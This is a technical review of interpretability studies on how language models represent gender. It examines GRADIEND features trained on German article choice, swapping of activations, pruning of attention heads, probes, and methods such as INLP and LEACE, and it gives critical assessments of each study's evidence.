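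Chance is a poor baseline for judging the overlap between lists. In a model with 109 million weights, two random lists of 1,000 would share only about 0.009 weights on average, so almost any overlap is far above chance. But some weights may have large gradients whatever word the model predicts, and these would be on every list. A comparison therefore needs control features that differ from the others only in the property under study.

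### One word in several grammatical roles

German has six singular forms of "the". The right one depends on the noun's gender and on its case, which marks its role in the sentence. The nominative is for subjects and the accusative for direct objects. The dative is for indirect objects and follows certain prepositions, and the genitive mostly expresses possession.

| Gender | Nominative | Accusative | Dative | Genitive |
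|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masculine | der | den | dem | des |
| Feminine | die | die | der | der |
| Neuter | das | das | dem | des |

The German article "der" covers three of the twelve singular combinations of gender and case. It is correct in "der Tisch" (the table, a masculine subject) and in "mit der Lampe" (with the lamp, a feminine noun in the dative). Replacing "der" with "die" can therefore mark a change of gender in one sentence and a change of case in another.

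Drechsel and colleagues used this ambiguity to test whether models choose articles by an abstract rule about gender and case or by memorised associations between words. They trained 19 GRADIEND features in each of six models: GermanBERT, GBERT, ModernGBERT, GermanGPT-2, the multilingual EuroBERT, and Llama-3.2-3B. Each feature contrasts two cells that differ in either gender or case, such as masculine and feminine in the nominative.

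The sentences came from German Wikipedia, and a grammar-tagging program called spaCy assigned each article to a cell. Each cell had 16,075 to 61,328 sentences. Drechsel and colleagues checked 240 sentences by hand and found about 83% correct, but only 70% in the masculine and neuter genitive. Many errors were other uses of the same word, such as "der" as a relative pronoun, which should add noise without favouring either hypothesis.

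### Training a feature to leave other cells alone

For the nominative feature, a sentence with "der Tisch" as its subject has "der" as its factual target and "die" as its alternative target. A sentence with "die Lampe" as its subject has these targets swapped. Sentences from the other ten cells have the correct article as both targets. In these identity pairs the two gradients are the same, so their difference is zero, and training pushes the decoder to output no change.

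This constraint does little to stop an edit from affecting cases that need no change. GRADIEND can satisfy it with h = 0 and b_d close to zero, so that W_d has no effect on the output for identity pairs. Training on identity pairs therefore teaches the encoder to recognise these cases. But when researchers edit the model, they set h to 1 or −1 themselves and add the same vector to the weights for all sentences.

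Drechsel and colleagues checked the encoders by correlating h with the expected values of +1 and −1 for the two trained cells and 0 for the identity pairs. Multiplied by 100, the correlations were as follows:

| Model | Lowest of 19 features | Highest of 19 features |
|---|---|---|
| GermanBERT | 90.7 | 98.4 |
| GBERT | 95.3 | 98.6 |
| ModernGBERT | 81.3 | 95.0 |
| EuroBERT | 50.6 | 72.9 |
| GermanGPT-2 | 51.0 | 71.1 |
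| Llama-3.2-3B | 50.5 | 67.0 |

Two different features have identical correlations in all six models, which looks like a copying error, but the general pattern doesn't depend on them.

An encoder that detected only the target word would score about as high as the weaker models. Suppose h is +1 when the target is "die", −1 when it is "der" and 0 otherwise. Three groups of identity pairs would then get the wrong value, and the correlation for the nominative feature would be 64. The actual correlations are 62 in EuroBERT, 57 in GermanGPT-2 and 59 in Llama. Drechsel and colleagues also observed that EuroBERT's identity pairs with "der" or "die" drifted towards the value for the target word.

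The high correlations in the German encoder models don't prove that the feature tracks gender and case either. The encoder's input for an identity pair is the gradient for the correct article, which almost vanishes when the model is confident, so h is also near zero whether or not the feature encodes grammar. When the alternative article differed from the correct one, these encoders often gave every "der"/"die" swap the value of the trained swap, even in cells with a different gender or case. As with the gender feature, the objection is that the feature may track particular words rather than a category, but here the two can be distinguished because the same article appears in several combinations of gender and case.

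### Three ways an edit could spread

Suppose an edit makes "die" more likely than "der" for masculine subjects, so that the model leans towards "die Tisch". Drechsel and colleagues describe three patterns that could appear in the other cells:

- **Local rule:** only the trained cell changes.
- **Generalised rule:** masculine nouns behave more like feminine ones in other cases too. "Mit dem Tisch" then shifts towards "mit der Tisch".
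- **Spillover:** "die" gains on "der" wherever "der" is correct. "Mit der Lampe" then shifts towards "mit die Lampe", although this has nothing to do with masculine subjects.

They applied each edit at several strengths. Among the versions that kept at least 99% of the model's performance on neutral sentences, they chose the one that made the new article most likely. The table gives the percentage-point change in the probability of "die" after the nominative edit.

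| Model | Masculine nominative (trained) | Feminine dative | Feminine genitive | Neutral sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GermanBERT | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.05 |
| GBERT | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.01 | −0.02 |
| ModernGBERT | 10.67 | 7.28 | 3.09 | 1.26 |
| EuroBERT | 7.36 | 0.48 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| GermanGPT-2 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The rises in the two feminine cells are statistically significant in all six models, even where they round to zero. "Die" is wrong in both cells, so these rises are spillover. Several other cells changed as the generalised rule predicts, which gives that rule some support too. Drechsel and colleagues conclude that the models combine structured generalisation with effects tied to the surface word.

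Across the seven edits in each model, 100 of the 126 changes in the three "der" cells were under one percentage point, although one in ModernGBERT reached 27 points. The cautious choice of strength partly explains why most changes were so small, and also makes it hard to judge whether the effects would matter in ordinary use.

Over all six models, 26 of the 42 edits changed neutral sentences significantly, though usually by a tiny amount. Drechsel and colleagues say that these changes were mostly not significant, which holds for GermanBERT and GBERT. In ModernGBERT, the nominative edit raised "die" by 1.26 points even on neutral sentences, so part of its apparent spillover may be a general preference for the new article. A German benchmark of 29 tasks showed little damage in the smaller models, but the researchers didn't run it on ModernGBERT or Llama.

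### Same words or same grammar

The overlap figures also support the surface-word explanation. Drechsel and colleagues grouped features that share the same two articles and reported the highest overlap between any two features in each group. Averaged over the six models, these maxima ranged from 75% to 90% across these groups. In the control group of four features, each with a different pair of articles, the average maximum was 38.9%.

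These maxima overstate the typical overlap. In GermanBERT, the "der"/"dem" pair with the most overlap reaches 80%, but both of its features were trained on swaps in the feminine dative, so they share half of their swapped data. The other two pairs in that group overlap by about 45%.

The counts in the paper's diagrams allow a fairer comparison. The two features in each pair below have no swapped cell in common. "Same change" means that both features contrast the same two genders or the same two cases. It also covers masculine and neuter "dem"/"des", where the features make the same change of case for different genders.

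| Features compared | Same articles | Same change | GermanBERT | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "das"/"die" in the nominative and in the accusative | Yes | Yes | 64% | 88% |
| "dem"/"des" for masculine and for neuter | Yes | Yes | 79% | 87% |
| "der"/"dem" as a change of case and as a change of gender | Yes | No | 45% | 86% |
| "der"/"des" as a change of case and as a change of gender | Yes | No | 49% | 75% |
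| Accusative/dative for neuter ("das"/"dem") and for feminine ("die"/"der") | No | Yes | 24% | 38% |
| Feminine/neuter in the accusative ("die"/"das") and in the dative ("der"/"dem") | No | Yes | 19% | 35% |

The last two rows have the lowest overlaps, even though the grammatical change is the same and only the articles differ. If the top weights represented abstract grammar, these overlaps should be high. In GermanBERT, features that share the same articles but not the same change overlap about twice as much. Grammar matters too, since features that share both overlap most.

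In Llama, the probability of "der" in the feminine dative and genitive did not follow the spillover pattern seen in the other models, and Drechsel and colleagues tentatively suggest that larger models memorise less. But in these counts, Llama's overlaps follow the words at least as strongly as GermanBERT's do. ModernGBERT, the second-largest model, also has some of the strongest spillover. The evidence for a trend with size is therefore weak.

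The main result doesn't seem to depend on the choice of k. Very short lists are sensitive to noise in the ranking, and very long ones overlap trivially, with 100% overlap when k equals the number of weights. Drechsel and colleagues found that the article groups overlapped more than the controls for every k they tried, up to 10,000.

### Could a model that follows rules give the same result?

Spillover and high overlap don't necessarily mean that the model memorises. A model could work out gender and case correctly and then use some of the same weights whenever it chooses between "der" and "die". In an invented example, the lead of "die" over "der" depends on three weights:

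- For a masculine subject, it is w_1 + w_2.
- For a feminine noun in the dative, it is w_1 + w_3.

Here w_2 responds to the masculine subject cell, w_3 responds to the feminine dative cell, and w_1 belongs to a later step that turns the result into a word. The gradient of the lead is (1, 1, 0) for the first cell and (1, 0, 1) for the second. With k = 2, their overlap is 50%, because both lists contain w_1. Adding 0.1 × (1, 1, 0) to the weights raises the lead by 0.2 in the first cell and, through w_1, by 0.1 in the second, even though each cell also has its own weight.

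This resembles the actual results, in which the trained cell usually changed most and other "der" cells changed less. The study shows that the weights found through gradients depend partly on the words, but it is much weaker evidence that the model lacks a rule. A better test would use invented nouns whose gender is clear from the context, because a model that had only memorised pairings of articles and nouns should fail it.

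Drechsel and colleagues acknowledge that their method could miss a rule whose implementation varies with the context, because each feature provides one direction for the update, scaled by a single number. They also tested no model larger than about 3 billion parameters. The results for GermanGPT-2 and Llama may partly reflect the added classifier that predicts the article.

They also argue that if models don't learn rules for such a small and regular system, they won't learn them for more complex ones. The opposite is at least as plausible, because a model can easily memorise six very common words but has more reason to learn a rule for a system with thousands of forms.

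### What this means for "she" and "he"

The German results suggest that many of the gender feature's top weights may be specific to choosing between "she" and "he", its only two target words. Calling them the model's gender weights would therefore require more evidence. An edit based on these weights could also change the choice between "she" and "he" where no stereotype is involved, just as the nominative edit changed articles in the dative.

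A similar test would be possible in English because "her" corresponds to "him" in "I saw her" and to "his" in "her book". One could train features for "she"/"he", "her"/"him", "her"/"his" and "woman"/"man", then compare their top weights. If the model has a general mechanism for gender, "she"/"he" and "woman"/"man" should overlap much more than control pairs that don't differ in gender. Testing "mother"/"father" after each edit would show whether greater overlap goes with a greater effect on other gendered pairs.

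The result might be better in English than in German, where a noun's grammatical gender is largely arbitrary, so a model has to learn much of it noun by noun. The English words "she", "woman" and "mother" share part of their meaning. BERT's gender encoder separated "mother" from "father" without training on either word, but this comparison would test the decoder.

### Forty-five features in one model

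In their paper on the GRADIEND software, Drechsel and Herbold extended the comparison to 45 features in a multilingual version of BERT. The features cover English gender, race, religion, German articles, English pronouns such as "I" and "they", and sentiment. Each feature contrasts two classes, such as Black and White, or positive and negative adjectives.

Related features often shared a noticeable portion of their top 1,000 weights. German features with the same two articles again overlapped more than other German features. Features from different families generally overlapped less, but race and religion overlapped more than most other unrelated families. The paper shows these values only as shades in a chart, so the difference is hard to quantify.

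The overlap may mean that the model connects race with religion, as much human writing does. It could also come from similarities in the words used to train the two families of features. Both families mask content words that are often capitalised and tied to a region or culture, such as "African" and "Jewish", while the pronoun and article features mask short function words. Training features on unrelated proper adjectives, such as the names of architectural styles, would help distinguish the two explanations. If these features overlapped with the race features as much as the religion features do, the type of word would be the more likely cause.

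### Which groups align

Overlap ignores signs, so it can't show whether Muslim aligns with Black or with White. Cross-encoding can. For an orienting class i and a class j whose examples Drechsel and Herbold test, the entry in their matrix is

M_ij = (1/n_i) Σ s_G μ_G(j).

The sum covers the n_i features trained with class i. For each feature G, μ_G(j) is the average of h over the examples of class j, and s_G is +1 or −1, chosen so that class i is at the positive end. In this invented case, the two directions disagree:

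| Orienting class | Examples tested | Values of h in the two features | Matrix entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muslim | Black | +0.5 (Muslim/Christian), +0.1 (Muslim/Jewish) | +0.3 |
| Black | Muslim | +0.2 (Black/White), −0.6 (Black/Asian) | −0.2 |

Black examples are nearer to Muslim than to the other two religions, but Muslim examples are nearer to Asian than to Black. An entry therefore describes an association relative to the alternatives in each feature, and its sign can change when the comparison is reversed.

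In multilingual BERT, the Muslim features placed both Asian and Black examples towards the Muslim end. The Asian race features also placed Muslim examples towards the Asian end, but the Black race features did not do the same, so only the link between Muslim and Asian was mutual.

The association between Muslim and negative sentiment is harder to interpret because the sentiment examples come from tweets and the religion examples from Wikipedia, so the encoders were working on an unfamiliar kind of text. This mismatch should affect positive and negative adjectives alike, so it doesn't fully explain the association if the two get clearly different values. The cross-encoding result also doesn't establish that the model gives negative adjectives a higher probability in sentences about Muslims than in matched sentences about Christians or Jews. Measuring those probabilities would be a more direct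 test.

Drechsel and Herbold hypothesise that the model may represent Muslims in a racialised and comparatively negative way, but they did not test this with null controls. They also ran the analysis on the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen-2.5 to check that the method works on causal models, but did not discuss whether the same associations appeared. The overlap between race and religion is not independent confirmation either, since both analyses use the same trained features and word lists.

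### How few weights are enough

The lists of 1,000 weights don't show how concentrated a feature is, because millions of other weights could matter nearly as much. The pruning experiment in the software paper offers some evidence. Drechsel and Herbold trained a feature for the contrast between nominative "der" and "die" on only the most important weights, and also checked whether it had the same top 1,000 as the unpruned feature.

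The feature pruned to the top 10% of weights recovered nearly all of the original top 1,000 weights, and the feature pruned to the top 1% recovered at least 90% of them in most settings. Using more than eight sample gradients made little difference. The encoder's correlations and the edit's effect on probabilities remained stable unless the pruning was very aggressive. Moderately pruned versions often changed the probabilities at least as much as the unpruned one.

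Recovering the top 1,000 weights is less impressive than it sounds. In a model with 100 million weights, a shortlist of the top 1% contains a million, a thousand times as many as it has to recover. Both rankings also depend on gradient size, so the largest entries in one should nearly always be near the top of the other.

The edit's effect on probabilities is better evidence, because it shows that changing a small share of the weights can be enough. But each pruned version could use a different step size, so a larger change to fewer weights may have made up for the ones left out. The experiment also lacks a random set of weights for comparison, which matters given Wang and Veitch's results. It covers only one grammatical feature and one training run, so it is weak evidence of how concentrated gender bias is.

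Neither the German study nor the software paper breaks down the top weights by layer, and the main text of the original GRADIEND paper does not do so for gender, race or religion. Every entry in W_d belongs to a known weight in a known layer, so anyone with a trained GRADIEND could easily count how many of its top 1,000 weights are in the embeddings and how many are in each layer above them.

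## Do other tests agree on the layers and the number of directions?

Counting GRADIEND's most affected weights in each layer would show which weights could change a prediction but not which produce the bias. Other researchers have tested parts of models more directly, by swapping activations between sentences, switching off attention heads or training a probe on every layer. The layers they identify range from the first to the last. They also disagree about whether gender occupies one direction or hundreds, partly because they count different things.

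### Swapping activations between two sentences

Causal mediation analysis comes from research on medical treatments. A drug may act on a disease directly, but it may also cause headaches, so that patients take aspirin, which affects the disease too. The method separates the effect that passes through the aspirin from the rest. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, treated parts of GPT-2 as the aspirin and the choice of pronoun as the outcome. For one sentence, it works as follows:

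1. Run the model on "The nurse said that". The next word is "he" with a probability of 3.1% and "she" with a probability of 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14.
2. Replace "nurse" with "man" and run the model again. Now "he" gets 31.5% and "she" 2.4%, a ratio of 13.1. The total effect is the relative change, 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 93.
3. Return to the nurse sentence, but give one component the activation it had in the "man" sentence. Suppose "he" rises to 6% and "she" falls to 20% (these two figures are invented). The ratio is then 0.30, and the indirect effect through this component is 0.30/0.14 − 1, or about 1.1.

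Repeating step 3 for every component shows which ones can change which pronoun the model predicts. Researchers can run the model on the same sentence with and without the intervention, a comparison that medical trials can't make for a single patient.

The word "man" is male by definition, so the swap brings factual gender into a sentence about a stereotype. A large indirect effect therefore shows that a component can pass gender on to the pronoun, but not that it carries the association between nurses and women when the model processes the original sentence.

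### Early neurons and middle heads

Vig and colleagues tested neurons and attention heads on different tasks. For neurons (single entries of an activation), they used 2,873 sentences like the one about the nurse and made the swap at the profession word. Effects were strongest in the initial token vectors and the first layer, with a smaller rise in the middle layers.

For attention heads, they used sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she". The continuation "was caring" fits the nurse and "was screaming" fits the farmer. They changed "she" to "he" and swapped each head's attention weights, which determine how much the last word draws on each earlier word. In the smallest standard GPT-2, with 12 layers of 12 heads, the effect was concentrated in the middle layers. Swapping just ten heads matched the effect of swapping all 144, and the first six the search selected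 were all in layers 4 and 5.

These effects come from training. A GPT-2 with random weights had a total effect of only 0.12 on the profession sentences, compared with 112 for the trained model, and its heads showed no such concentration. The trained model's heads seem to work mostly independently, because the sum of their separate effects was close to the effect of swapping them all at once.

When Vig and colleagues tested gender-neutral language, by replacing the profession with "person" and measuring the probability of "they", the effect was spread much more evenly over the layers. They conclude that the model has no distinct, compact representation of gender-neutral reference. However, "they" may also refer to a group, as in "The accountant said that they need to pay taxes", and the experiment can't separate the two uses.

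### Late heads in the same model

Chintam, Beloch and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying and Adapting Transformer-Components Responsible for Gender Bias*, also studied the smallest standard GPT-2, but found the important heads mainly in the last four layers. They compared three ways of finding them:

- Causal mediation tests each head separately.
- Automated circuit discovery goes through the connections between components and removes those that the model's pronoun preference doesn't need.
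- DiffMask+, their own method, learns a number between 0 and 1 for each head, which sets how far to replace its output. Training rewards a large change in the pronoun, few replaced heads and little change in the model's other predictions.

All three methods ranked the same five heads in their top ten. Two random sets of ten heads out of 144 would share about 0.7 heads on average, so this is far more agreement than chance would produce. But the three methods used the same sentences and swapped in activations from the same altered versions of them, so they aren't independent tests.

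Chintam and colleagues attribute the contrast with the middle-layer result to the choice of dataset. The two attention experiments also use different tasks. In "The nurse said that", the model has not yet produced a pronoun, and the swap takes place at the last word. In the sentence about the farmer, the pronoun is already there and must be linked to the person it refers to. Different heads could easily handle these two tasks.

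Another experiment partly supports this explanation. Chintam and colleagues trained only the selected heads on text with equal numbers of masculine and feminine pronouns. Training the DiffMask+ heads lowered the model's preference for stereotyped sentences on CrowS-Pairs from 58% to 55%, while the same training on ten random heads had no benefit. On WinoBias, which tests what pronouns refer to, training the selected heads improved the result by 0.9% to 1.4%, less than the 1.9% from training random heads. Heads found with one kind of sentence apparently mattered for one bias test and not for the other. Still, training all the attention modules in the last four layers improved WinoBias by 4.2%, so late layers can affect that task.

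### Pruning and restoring

Pruning removes parts of a model to see what changes. In *Gender Biases and Where to Find Them* (2022), Joniak and Aizawa used movement pruning, which keeps the weights fixed and trains a score for each attention head, or for each square block inside the heads' matrices. The scores determine which of these to switch off so that the model does well on a debiasing objective. This finds parts whose removal reduces the measured bias, but as with edits, the bias may not arise in those parts.

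Scores for individual heads show bias spread across more layers than the swapping experiments do. According to *Bias A-head?* (2023), most of the 144 heads in each of BERT-base and GPT-2 small have almost no effect on the SEAT association test. The few heads with a large effect appear in all layers.

*Fairness-Aware Structured Pruning in Transformers* (2023) compared five social biases in GPT-2 and found that attention heads that strongly affected one bias tended to strongly affect the others, except for religion. Among the top 20% of heads for each bias, head 136 appeared in all five lists and head 133 in four. If the numbers run layer by layer through 144 heads, both are in the last layer. It would be premature to call a head that affects so many biases a bias head, because it may do something more general, such as raising the probability of whatever word is already most likely.

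Chen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying and Mitigating Social Bias Knowledge in Language Models*, traced whole layers by reversing the direction of the swap. They first run the model on a biased prompt, such as one about a mother looking after a child, and save the activations. They then replace "Mom" with "Dad", and finally restore the saved activation at one layer while the model processes the "Dad" prompt. With P for the probability of the biased phrase in the first run, P* in the second and P*_ℓ after restoring layer ℓ,

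total effect = P − P* and indirect effect of layer ℓ = P*_ℓ − P*.

For example, if the three probabilities are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.4, the total effect is 0.3, and restoring that layer recovers 0.2. Chen and colleagues call the layer with the largest indirect effect decisive and add a small trainable network to it. In BERT, this lowered the gender stereotype score on StereoSet from 60.3% to 51.2%. The model also kept 95.8% of its answers on commonsense facts, such as mothers giving birth, compared with 66.7% after INLP. The edit worked well, but Wang and Veitch's experiment on truthfulness is a reason not to treat this as confirmation that the layer is decisive.

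### Where a probe can read gender

*Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations* (Zakizadeh and Pilehvar, 2025) instead tested how easily a labelled probe can read gender from each layer. It used 396,347 biographies from Bias in Bios and measured description length rather than accuracy. Suppose someone has the activations for 1,000 biographies and needs the gender labels. Sending the labels without using the activations takes 1,000 bits, one per label. If a probe learns from the first labels and predicts the later ones, each later label takes −log₂(p) bits, where p is the probability the probe gave that label. If the whole list then takes 100 bits, the compression is 1,000/100 = 10. High compression means that the probe learned gender quickly and predicted it well.

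Compression followed a similar pattern in BERT, RoBERTa and JINA, an encoder for document search. It fell until close to the final layers, then rose to its highest value in the last one. At the low point, a network with random weights scored higher than the trained model. This may be because biographies contain pronouns, and random layers pass that information on without processing it.

Zakizadeh and Pilehvar define a layer as biased if its compression clearly exceeds that of the random network. By that definition, the layers around the low point would be unbiased. Yet *Is She Even Relevant?* (Klein, Manna and Vanmassenhove, 2026) describes an earlier experiment on BERT in which removing a gender direction reduced bias most in layers 7 to 10 of 12. Removing it from a single attention head had very little effect. Gender may therefore be hard for a probe to read in layers where changing it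 still affects the model's behaviour.

The mismatch also appeared when Zakizadeh and Pilehvar tested debiased models. Some debiasing methods reduced bias in the models' predictions but made gender easier to read from the models' activations. A method can apparently weaken the link between gender and the output without removing gender from the activations.

### One route, several answers

The table includes the late layers that Cyberey and colleagues found by matching projections to the model's predictions.

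| Method | Model | What was measured | Where the effect lay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped neurons (Vig and colleagues) | GPT-2 | Effect of the profession word on "he" and "she" | Token vectors and first layer |
| Swapped attention (Vig and colleagues) | GPT-2 small | Effect of the pronoun on who it refers to | Middle layers, especially 4 and 5 |
| Swapped head outputs (Chintam and colleagues) | GPT-2 small | Effect at the last word on "he" and "she" | Mostly the last four layers |
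| Scores for heads (*Bias A-head?*) | BERT-base, GPT-2 small | Effect on an association test | A few heads in all layers |
| Removed direction (cited by Klein and colleagues) | BERT | Reduction in bias | Layers 7 to 10 |
| Labelled probe (Zakizadeh and Pilehvar) | BERT, RoBERTa, JINA | How easily gender can be read | Highest in the last layer |
| Weighted direction (Cyberey and colleagues) | Eight chat and instruction models | Match with the model's own predictions | Three quarters to nine tenths of the way through |

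Most of these results could be true of the same model. Suppose a 12-layer model is given "The nurse said that", and the vector at "nurse" encodes the stereotype from the first layer on. Only one attention head, in layer 9, copies it to "that", the position from which the model predicts the next word.

| Test | Layers 1 to 8 | Layers 9 to 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Reading gender at "nurse" | Works | Works |
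| Reading gender at "that" | Fails | Works |
| Changing the pronoun by a swap at "nurse" | Works | Fails |
| Changing the pronoun by a swap at "that" | Fails | Works |

A swap at "nurse" after layer 8 comes too late, because the layer 9 head has already read the old vector or no longer reads from that position. Testing the heads would identify only layer 9. A gradient-based method like GRADIEND can instead find useful weights at every stage, because changing the token vectors, the layer 9 head or the later layers could make "she" less likely.

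Real models are more complicated, but the main findings in GPT-2 fit this kind of route. Swaps worked best in the earliest layers at the profession word and in late layers at the last word. Chintam and colleagues suggest that the late heads carry gender from the profession to the end of the sentence, after earlier MLPs have added information to the profession's vector. The association test doesn't trace a prediction through the model, which may be why it identifies heads in every layer.

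The route may differ when the gendered word doesn't describe the person. *Guilt by Association* (Chen, West and Gonen, 2026) compared sentences such as "Someone shopped at a cosmetics store" and "Someone walked past a cosmetics store". It measured how far each sentence shifted the next-word prediction towards the stereotyped pronoun, relative to a neutral sentence. In four base models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, the average shift in log-odds was 0.81 when the person used the shop and 0.66 when they only passed it. A shift of 0.66 nearly doubles the odds of the stereotyped pronoun, even though walking past a shop is no evidence about the person. Because these figures describe only outputs, they don't show which layers are involved. Finding the layers would require swapping activations at the name of the shop, whereas the GPT-2 experiments changed the word for a person.

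### How many directions does gender need?

Iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which Ravfogel and colleagues introduced in 2020, removes gender in repeated rounds:

1. Train a linear classifier on activations with gender labels.
2. Subtract each activation's projection onto the classifier's direction, so that this classifier can no longer separate the groups.
3. Train a new classifier on what remains, and repeat until no classifier does better than chance.

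According to Klein and colleagues, Ravfogel and colleagues argue that gender is distributed across hundreds of directions, more than the few that earlier methods removed.

LEACE, which Belrose and colleagues published in 2023, needs no rounds. If two groups have the same average activation, a linear classifier trained with a standard loss can do no better than if it ignored the activations. LEACE uses a formula based on averages and covariances to directly calculate the smallest edit that makes the group averages equal. Chintam and colleagues judge that LEACE removes linearly encoded gender convincingly.

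The two methods can give very different counts for the same data. In an invented example, the average female activation is (2, 1) and the average male activation is (−2, −1). A classifier relies almost entirely on the second entry, because it hardly varies within each group while the first varies a lot.

| Step | Female average | Male average |
|---|---|---|
| Original activations | (2, 1) | (−2, −1) |
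| INLP, after removing (0, 1) | (2, 0) | (−2, 0) |
| INLP, after also removing (1, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Removing only the direction from one average to the other | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

INLP needs two rounds because the classifier's direction differs from the line between the two groups' averages. Removing that line equalises the averages in one round. For any two groups, LEACE also moves activations only along that line, but it chooses how far to move each one so that the overall change is as small as possible.

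The hundreds of directions are therefore partly a result of how INLP works and don't show that the model has hundreds of separate gender mechanisms. LEACE's single direction doesn't show that there is only one mechanism either, because the difference between two averages can combine signals from many sources. Both methods also leave nonlinear information behind.

### Spread over many entries or many directions

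Klein and colleagues tested how gender is spread in a Dutch BERT that they trained from scratch on 508 books. They collected activations for words such as "vader" (father) and "moeder" (mother) from real sentences and trained a linear classifier on labelled examples to tell female from male words. The classifier's accuracy rose from 50% to around 92% by about the twentieth pass through the training text and hardly improved afterwards.

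They then repeated the test with single entries of the 768-entry activation. The best entry, number 211, reached just over 77% accuracy. Removing it from the full activation made almost no difference, which is good evidence that the model has no single gender neuron.

A single direction can still be spread over many entries of the activation. The direction (0.6, 0.8), from the example at the start of this report, uses both entries. Klein and colleagues' main classifier computes just one projection, using all 768 entries, and gets 92% of the words right. Their result is therefore compatible with one direction that accounts for most of the difference between female and male words.

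They also found that many single entries identified male words well, but only a few identified female words well. They take this to mean that the model treats male as the default and female as the marked case. That may be true, but the asymmetry may also partly reflect guessing by weak classifiers. They measured recall, which is the share of a group that the classifier labels correctly. A classifier that learned almost nothing and answered "male" nearly every time would have high recall for male words and low recall for female words.

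### Words that still cluster

In 2019, Gonen and Goldberg found that words still cluster by gender after debiasing has removed the gender direction. For instance, a method may move "nurse" away from "woman" but leave it near "receptionist" and other stereotyped words. Levy and colleagues explain that the test measures the share of each word's 100 nearest neighbours that had a gender bias before the removal, then correlates that share with the word's original bias. This correlation hardly fell in their own BERT experiment.

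Gonen and Goldberg's finding is a strong objection to calling such vectors unbiased, because a later system that learns to reject one word in a cluster may well reject its neighbours too. The finding is weaker evidence that gender itself remains, because stereotyped words also share topics. The most female-biased words in Levy and colleagues' data included "lipstick", "skirts" and "pretty", and the most male-biased included "president", "politician" and "captain". Lipstick and skirts would probably still be neighbours in a model that had never linked either to women, because both concern appearance. Comparing each stereotyped word with neutral words on the same topic would help distinguish the two explanations.

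### Why one number can't settle the count

GRADIEND has only one number between its encoder and decoder, so it returns one feature no matter how many the model uses. Methods that keep only the first principal component or the difference between two averages have the same limit.

Even perfect separation of the classes wouldn't show that one number is enough. Suppose a model uses one weight to link names to pronouns and another to link jobs to pronouns. The gradient differences in this invented case are:

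| Context | Gradient difference | Best reconstruction from h = ±1 | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female name | (2, 0) | (1, 1) | 2 |
| Female-typed job | (0, 2) | (1, 1) | 2 |
| Male name | (−2, 0) | (−1, −1) | 2 |
| Male-typed job | (0, −2) | (−1, −1) | 2 |

If h is +1 for the two female contexts and −1 for the two male ones, it correlates perfectly with gender. But the decoder can only output an average of the two mechanisms, so it misses half of the squared length of every gradient difference. With two numbers in the middle instead of one, it could reconstruct all four differences exactly.

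The reconstruction error can therefore help show whether one direction is enough, which the correlation can't. One could train versions of GRADIEND with one, two and five numbers and compare their errors on new sentences. If the second number clearly reduced the error, and changing it also altered predictions about gender, one direction would not be enough. The training sentences would have to include jobs as well as names, because GRADIEND can't find a second mechanism that its training data don't involve.

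### Social gender, grammatical gender and stereotype

A gender direction may combine several properties that linguists distinguish. Dutch is useful for testing this because many job titles have both a neutral form, such as "verpleger" (nurse), and a female form, such as "verpleegster". Klein and colleagues put both forms into sentences such as "De vrouw is een verpleger" (The woman is a nurse) and projected the job title's activation onto their gender direction. The projection matched the subject's gender in 82.5% of the sentences that fit a stereotype but in only 43.7% of those that went against one.

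The table rearranges their figures to separate the influences more clearly. It gives the share of job titles that fell on the female side of the direction.

| Job | Male subject, neutral form | Female subject, neutral form | Female subject, female form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly done by women | 60% | 60% | 97% |
| Mostly done by men | 7% | 9% | 83% |

Changing the subject from a man to a woman made almost no difference. The stereotype made a difference of about 50 percentage points, and the female suffix raised the share by 37 points for jobs that mostly women do and by 74 points for other jobs. Klein and colleagues derived the direction from words such as "father" and "mother", not from jobs, so factual gender and stereotype evidently share much of that direction.

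The title of Klein and colleagues' paper suggests that BERT ignores explicit gender cues, which goes further than their test can show. They measured only the job title's last-layer vector. In masked language modelling, that vector helps predict the word at its own position, so it is likely to represent the job title more than the subject. The model may still hold the subject's gender at another position and use it to choose a later pronoun. Klein and colleagues say that their conclusions don't extend to the model's performance on other tasks.

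Grammatical gender seems easier to separate. Xiao and Li (2026), in *Estimating Grammatical Gender Directions in Contextual Embeddings under Controlled and Natural Contexts*, took nearly 6,000 inanimate nouns in each of Spanish and French. Inanimate things have no sex, so the difference between the average feminine and the average masculine noun should be mostly grammatical. They removed the direction of this difference from the last-layer activations of several BERT-like models, then measured how much of the difference remained for nouns and for 100 pairs of job titles in each language, such as "actor" and "actriz".

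Removing the direction estimated from nouns in short fixed templates closed 96% to 99% of the gap between masculine and feminine nouns, but left 76% to 92% of the gap between male and female job titles. Removing the direction estimated from Wikipedia sentences generally closed slightly less of the noun gap, probably because the surrounding text added other differences.

The figure for nouns mainly shows that the direction carries over to nouns that Xiao and Li had held out, because removing the difference between two averages is bound to close the gap between them. This may also be why the simple difference beat the two trained classifiers they tried. The figure for job titles is more interesting, but they describe the score inconsistently. In one passage, they measure the remaining gap along the direction they have just removed, where every projection would be zero. In another, they measure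 it along a separate direction for semantic gender, and only this version fits the published numbers. On that reading, about 8% to 24% of the gap between "actor" and "actriz" came from grammatical gender.

This agrees with earlier work on fixed word vectors by Zhou and colleagues (2019), which Klein and colleagues describe. Zhou and colleagues built a semantic gender direction from words such as "man" and "woman", and a grammatical gender direction from nouns such as "water" and "table". Male and female job titles lay symmetrically along the grammatical direction, but along the semantic direction the female titles lay further to the female side than the male titles did to the male side.

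None of this separates stereotype from factual gender in Spanish or French. An "actriz" is a woman by definition, so the gap that remained for job titles may be entirely factual. Klein and colleagues propose using invented job titles such as "blorateur" and "bloratrice", which have a gendered ending but no stereotype because nobody has done the job. Separating grammatical gender from stereotype and factual gender is also harder in Dutch, which doesn't mark inanimate nouns as masculine or feminine as Spanish does.
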